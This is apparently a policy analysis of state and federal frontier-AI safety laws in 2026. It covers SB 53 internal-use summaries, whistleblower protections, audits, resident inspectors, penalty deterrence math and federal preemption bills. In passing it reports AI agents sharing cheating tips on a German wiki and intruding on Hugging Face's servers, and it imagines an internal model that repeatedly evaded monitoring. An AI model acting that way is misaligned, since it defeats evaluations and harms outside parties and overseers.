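Companies are likely to use their own most capable models before anyone else does, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Under SB 53, the only regular report on such models is a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Large developers send it to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

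The word "any" creates a loophole, because a company that has done no assessments has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty, with no minimum standard for assessments, rewards companies for doing fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring each company to describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks, but the company decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them.

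A useful summary may also fail to reach anyone who can act on it. The California Legislature told the office to restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". The act expressly lets the state share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the governor, lawmakers and the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Keeping them from federal officials would make little sense, because those officials would have to respond if a summary revealed a threat to national security.

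The act also does not expressly give the summaries to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties. Suppose a company publicly claims that its internal models are under reliable control, while its latest summary describes one that repeatedly evaded monitoring. The Office of Emergency Services could hold the best evidence that the claim is false without the attorney general knowing. The attorney general could argue that enforcement is a "need to know", but lawmakers could settle the question by adding one sentence to the act.

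### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials about things that required reports don't cover. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that SB 53 protects two groups. The first is all employees. Under California's general whistleblower law, employers can't retaliate against any employee for reporting a suspected violation to a government agency. SB 53 makes it illegal to break a safety framework, hide a reportable incident or mislead people about catastrophic risk, so an engineer or a salesperson can now report any of these.

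Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. These are the people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a catastrophic risk.

The difference could have mattered in OpenAI's wiki incident. Suppose someone in marketing had learned that the company's agents were exchanging cheating tips on a German website, and had told the attorney general. OpenAI's silence about the wiki was probably not illegal in itself, so to be protected, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken a law in some other way, such as by ignoring its framework. Someone on the safety team could have reported the danger itself, but would have needed reasonable cause to connect the wiki to catastrophic harm. SB 53 would not have protected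 either of them for going to a journalist.

Earlier drafts covered every employee, as well as contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, removed most of these people. The governor's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for leaving out external auditors too. The gap is serious because AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and evaluation, so some of the people who see the raw results can't safely report a company that misdescribes those results.

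Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that companies were worried about their trade secrets and about public disputes. The secrecy argument isn't very strong, since the act protects reports to officials, which it exempts from public records law, and reports to certain people inside the company.

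The law lets covered employees report a catastrophic danger before it harms anyone, and all employees can report a violation even if it hurts nobody. The Public Press overstates the law's limits when it describes employees as protected, in most cases, only after a problem has caused injury or death. But Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy had a point when she said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict so much damage. The law requires only reasonable cause, but few people would want to risk their careers on how a court applies that test. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's existing law covers contractors and protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

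An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also order a temporary remedy and make the company pay the employee's legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large frontier developer.

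Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and each quarter it must share reports with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These records could be important in a case about false statements. If the directors had read a warning that the company's monitoring didn't work, the company would struggle to show that its later public praise of that monitoring was reasonable.

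### Independent audits

An audit can reveal what happens inside a company without an employee having to risk speaking up. Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must have appropriate experience, get access to all necessary materials, and follow the company's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026).

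An auditor is more likely to find violations if it checks more of the company's work. Suppose a company's framework required 200 separate checks a year, and staff skipped 10. An auditor that examined 20 of the 200 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one omission. Examining 60 would raise the chance to about 97%. If audits are annual, customers may have been using the model for months before the auditor finds the omission.

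Auditors need to know how to test AI systems and how to check whether a company followed its own procedures. METR and Redwood Research, which assessed the behavior of OpenAI's models after the July attack, know how to do the testing. An accounting firm may know little about AI systems but has long experience of checking procedures. Illinois mainly needs auditors who can check procedures, but one who doesn't know how to test AI systems may not notice that a test was too easy to reveal anything.

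California will set requirements for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems, under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. DLA Piper notes that a draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license verification organizations and require large developers to hire them, and that Virginia is studying the idea.

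Registration won't remove the conflict of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an auditor that upset one of them could lose a large part of its income. A public body could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies and collecting the fees itself.

The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois act as a shift from documenting risk management to showing that it works as intended. But the company writes the framework, so, as Gallagher warned, an audit may show only that the company followed its own undemanding terms.

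In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* pointed out how little outside assessment of AI companies existed. American state law will leave most such assessment to voluntary arrangements until 2028.

### Subpoenas and inspectors inside companies

A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal messages and unfavorable test results that it would not volunteer. But investigators need to know roughly what to ask for, and they usually find out only after something has gone wrong. California served its September 30 subpoena on OpenAI more than two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, and the state says the company's answers were badly incomplete. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, demand more documents. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies investigative powers.

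Inspectors who work inside a company can ask questions before a release. In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed stationing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The bill is not law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and federal examiners already work inside the largest banks.

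A resident inspector at an AI company could watch tests live, read monitoring alerts and compare a draft system card with the test results. A government evaluator could also have an advantage over a private auditor in the most dangerous fields, because officials with security clearances may know which biological or nuclear information is sensitive.

But access achieves little if inspectors cannot act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had already identified 31 problems that the bank had not fixed. Inspectors may also come to sympathize with the people they work beside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reduces this risk by limiting how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Inspectors may also hope to be hired by the company they inspect, and AI companies' high salaries would make this problem worse. Each inspector is also another person who could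 leak or lose a company's secrets, so a state would need to meet security standards as strict as the company's own.

### Outside watchdogs

Groups such as The Midas Project check what companies publish for missing tests and broken deadlines. They compare a framework with the system card for a new model, or an old version of a framework with its replacement. This method costs little and needs nobody's permission. It led to the public accusations over GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Deep Think.

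Watchdogs can rarely answer the questions they raise, because the evidence is in the company's records. When a company promises little or leaves a subject out, they also have nothing to compare its conduct with.

Some of the best information in 2026 came from outsiders who found traces of what the models had done. Hugging Face saw the intrusion on its own servers, and independent researchers found the agents' edits on the German wiki. Outsiders cannot detect misconduct this way if it happens entirely on the company's own computers.

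### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Every redaction protects a secret but makes outside scrutiny harder. Publishing a detailed account of a safeguard's weaknesses could help an attacker, but a company could also cite "public safety" to hide an embarrassing test result.

Belfield's compromise for security, in which the public learns whether a company meets its commitments and trusted bodies get the details, could cover other subjects too:

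| Subject | For the public | For officials only |
|---|---|---|
| Test for help with biological weapons | The type of test, who ran it and whether the model reached the company's threshold | The questions and the model's answers |
| A way around a safeguard | That testers found one, and whether the company has fixed it | The method |
| Security of model weights | The standard promised, and whether a reviewer confirmed it | The defenses and their known weaknesses |
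| An incident | The date, what the model did and who suffered harm | Activity logs and any software flaws not yet fixed |

SB 53 only partly solves this problem, because a company can withhold the redacted parts of its framework and system cards unless investigators ask for them. Requiring the company to send unredacted versions to a secure state office would cost it almost nothing and would let officials check whether the redactions were necessary. The law could also make some redactions expire, for example once the company has fixed the flaw they concealed.

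Confidentiality can protect companies, but it can also protect officials from criticism. If the Office of Emergency Services received an alarming report and did nothing, the public might never find out. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but it has to combine the information and remove companies' names. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers under the act, OpenAI and xAI, so the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

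Secrecy can leave useful questions about an incident unasked. Arnold and Llerena point out that in the public discussion of the Hugging Face attack, academics, skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked many of the most useful questions, including what instructions the models had received and how strong the testing environment was. Officials reading a confidential report might not have thought of them all.

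### Proposals after the first year

Besides stronger evaluation, Singer and colleagues recommended in November 2026 that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation would make the gaps in internal reporting much more dangerous, because a company's models could improve a lot in the three months between summaries. Singer and colleagues also say the state must decide early how to sort incident information, since the decision will affect how California manages risks for years.

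The state has started to respond. In September, after the year's incidents, Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. In *RTFB* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the bill, provided that lawmakers fix its technical problems, saying it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been".

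## Penalties, enforcers and jurisdiction

A company that breaks its safety framework may come out ahead even if it gets caught. A fine deters a breach only if

*p* × *F* × *n* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities detect the breach and prove it, *F* is the fine for each violation, *n* is the number of violations, and *G* is what the company gains. SB 53 limits *F* to $1 million. It doesn't define a single violation, so much of a penalty case could turn on *n*.

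### Whether $1 million is enough

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, or $1 million in less than 18 minutes. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million about every 79 seconds.

Deterrence depends on what the company gains from the breach, though, not on its total revenue. Suppose a company with $30 billion in annual revenue has promised to run ten safety tests before every release. Running them would delay a new model by a month and cost 4% of that month's revenue, or $100 million. The company skips the tests, and there is a one-in-four chance that the state finds out and proves it.

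| What the court counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release | 1 | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Each skipped test | 10 | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Each day the untested model is on sale, for 30 days | 30 | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| Each skipped test on each of those days | 300 | $300 million | $75 million |

The company breaks even at 400 violations, so skipping the tests saves money on all of these counts. The real fine would probably be even lower, because SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation and a court would not impose the maximum every time.

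The state could add violations of other duties. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) lists four failures that can lead to a fine: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the framework. If the company also announced that it had run all ten tests, it would have both failed to follow its framework and made a prohibited statement.

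Penalties for false statements could add up faster than penalties for skipped tests, because companies repeat the statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The fine was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court counted each business customer that received a false system card as a separate violation of SB 53, the breach in the example would become unprofitable at 400 customers. Nobody knows whether a court would count violations this way.

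### What the other regimes charge

| | Maximum fine | Who seeks or imposes it | Expected fine for one violation in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through a court | $250,000 |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, through a court | $250,000 |
| Illinois, from January 1, 2027 | Same as New York | Attorney general, through a court | $250,000 |
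| European Union, since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | $225 million |

New York's fines were originally $10 million and $30 million. The amendment that Morrison Foerster described cut them to a tenth of that, closer to California's. Even a $10 million fine would have had an expected cost of only $2.5 million in the example.

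The current text of the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) leaves some doubt about when the $3 million limit applies. Ten skipped tests could cost a company up to $28 million if a "subsequent" violation is any that follows another, but at most $10 million if it must come after a court has already penalized the company. Illinois has the same two limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that a company can also be fined for failing to get its yearly audit.

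The European fine is the only one in the table that would deter the company in the example. At the maximum of $900 million, it would do so even if the chance of detection and proof were as low as 12%. But Article 101 of the AI Act punishes breaches of the Act, not of the voluntary Code of Practice, so the Commission couldn't fine a company just for departing from the company's own framework. It would have to show that the company had intentionally or negligently failed in a duty under the Act, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025, into compliance.

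American states can obtain very large sums when the law lets them count widespread harm. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that its platforms harmed children, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The upper limit of that settlement equals 17,100 maximum fines under SB 53. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but it also had to change its products and accept an independent auditor.

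### Tools that may work better than a fixed fine

**Daily fines** add up until a company fixes the breach, which gives it a reason to act if the fines are large enough. New York charges $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about a second. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, capped fines at $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If each was fined at that maximum, ten skipped tests would reach the break-even point of 400 fines after 40 days.

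A court order can take away what a company gains by breaking its promise. If a judge ordered the company to withdraw its model until it had run the ten tests, it would lose the extra month of sales. New York's original act expressly let the attorney general ask for such an order, as the superseded text in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) shows. SB 53's own penalty clause contains no such provision. These orders are hard to get quickly, because a judge has to understand a technical dispute before interfering with a product that millions of people use.

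Personal liability directly affects the people who make the decision, whereas a fine comes out of the company's money. Since 2002, an American chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report has risked up to ten years in prison. Lawmakers could similarly require a named executive to certify before each release that the company had carried out the safeguards in its framework. That executive would have a strong reason to ask whether the ten tests were finished. The penalty should cover only knowingly false statements of fact, because it would be unfair to jail someone over a disputed phrase like OpenAI's "in conjunction with".

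Governments can also refuse to buy from a company that breaks its commitments. Federal agencies can already bar a contractor for serious misconduct, generally for up to three years. A ban would hurt a company with large government contracts but hardly affect one that sells mainly to consumers. Officials could also easily misuse this power to punish a company for keeping its restrictions. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

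The strongest tool is requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model. This reduces *G* to almost nothing, because skipping a test no longer gets the model to market sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a proposed federal system of this kind would be only as effective as the agency running it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute counted roughly five frontier labs, few enough that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

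### The case against heavy fines

A large fine also falls on honest companies that make mistakes. Suppose a company tries hard to keep a precise promise but still has a 5% chance each year of accidentally breaking it and being fined. The promise costs the company an average of $50,000 a year if the fine is $1 million, and $45 million a year if the fine is $900 million. If the promise brings in $10 million a year in extra business from customers who value it, the company will retain the promise under the small fine and withdraw it under the large one.

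Companies would also disclose less. OpenAI's critics based much of their case over GPT-5.3-Codex on admissions in the company's system card. If $900 million had been at stake, the company's lawyers would probably have removed those admissions.

Legislatures can address both problems without keeping every fine at $1 million. They can make important promises mandatory, so that companies can't delete them, and charge much less for a breach that a company reports itself. The discount has to be large enough, because a company that discovers its own breach will compare the certain, reduced fine with *p* × *F*, the expected fine if it hides the breach. With a one-in-four chance of being caught and a $400 million fine, the company gains by confessing only if the reduced fine is less than $100 million. With the same chance of being caught and SB 53's $1 million fine, the reduced fine would have to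 be less than $250,000. Lawmakers could therefore reserve the heaviest fines for companies that conceal a breach or knowingly lie about it, which would leave a careful company with little to fear.

### Who may sue

Only each state's attorney general can seek civil penalties under the three state laws. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, but California's SB 53 has no such clause, according to Wilson Sonsini. A Californian who lost money because of a violation might try to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but could ask only for repayment and a court order. Whistleblowers who sue over retaliation can obtain only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

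Leaving penalties to one public official has advantages. The official can interpret vague frameworks consistently, see confidential material, and overlook minor violations, such as a test that finished three days late. Private plaintiffs would also struggle to show that a skipped test had injured them. If any customer could demand $1 million per violation, companies might pay to settle weak claims and promise less in future.

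Private lawsuits can also challenge companies for being cautious. After Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that they would slow development, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

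But if only one office can act, its budget and politics largely determine *p*. An attorney general may lack technical staff, or may not want to sue a major employer in the state. The July FRONTIER bill would have let both the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general enforce it, so one reluctant office could not have blocked every case. A law could also let private people sue on the government's behalf. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can bring the case and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. With SB 53's penalty limit, that share would be at most $300,000 per violation, probably too little to pay for a difficult case against a frontier developer.

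The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face break-in were the two most likely to lead to a case under SB 53, but neither had publicly done so by early December 2026. There could still be an undisclosed investigation or settlement. The attorney general's yearly reports, which ZwillGen says begin on January 1, 2027, will cover anonymized information from whistleblowers, but the act doesn't require them to list penalties.

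SB 53's first year provides little evidence about whether its fines deter violations. Few cases could mean that companies complied, or that the state missed violations or found them too hard to prove.

### Developers the laws cannot easily reach

The state laws formally apply to developers anywhere in the world. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover any frontier developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use. But fines can be hard to collect from foreign companies. A company with offices or customers in the United States could lose assets or business there if it doesn't pay, but one that merely lets Americans use its website can ignore the judgment, and courts abroad often refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The EU handles this somewhat better by requiring foreign providers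 of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, unless they release the model under an open-source licence and it poses no systemic risk.

A foreign developer may also fall outside the definitions. According to its published figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model of December 2024, about a thirtieth of the American threshold. A company that builds a strong model with that little computation has no duties under SB 53, wherever it is based.

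A developer that releases a model's weights for download has to follow its framework up to the release. Afterwards, anyone can remove the model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, so a court order to withdraw the model would achieve very little. Checks before release therefore matter much more for open models than penalties afterwards. SB 53's duties apply to developers, so they don't cover a business that only runs someone else's model. It is less clear whether they cover a large company that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model. The act counts fine-tuning and original training together, so a small amount of extra training might make the company a frontier developer, but a court could decide that lawmakers meant only companies that do most of the training themselves.

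A company with little revenue can still be large. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold any product. If a company like that trained a frontier model, it would need no framework under SB 53 and would face no fine. Lawmakers could close this gap by counting money spent on training as well as revenue, since a start-up that can pay for one of the world's largest training runs can afford to write a framework.

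### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes its methods as including Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the order gave the FTC a role in challenging the laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute; overriding one takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

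Congress came closer to overriding the states in June 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated the Great American AI Act, a draft that would have turned the three-state model into federal law. Companies that broke it would have faced civil penalties and court orders, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. The draft would also have let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards. In exchange, it would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

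Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law. A federal law that replaces state laws gives companies one set of rules, which saves them money and prevents contradictory demands. But if the federal rules are weak or an administration declines to enforce them, no state can apply its own rules instead.

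The sponsors narrowed that part of the draft in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. The bill had three sponsors from each party and went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Anthropic, which had publicly proposed in June that an agency be able to block dangerous releases, then circulated its own draft. After the text leaked in October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

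By early December, Congress had three major proposals, none of them law: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
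|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Approval required before release | Standards set by the government |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

SAFE AI would change safety commitments the most. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but following them would no longer be enough. CAISI could require a company to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would turn a promise about the pace of development into a legal duty. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so a company like Hugging Face could seek compensation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan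 AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

Its main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would start 18 months later. At their 2026 pace, companies would release several generations of models in that time, and the state laws would remain the main source of binding commitments.

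All three proposals will have to start again in the next Congress unless the current one passes them before it ends on January 3, 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Trump promised in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted.
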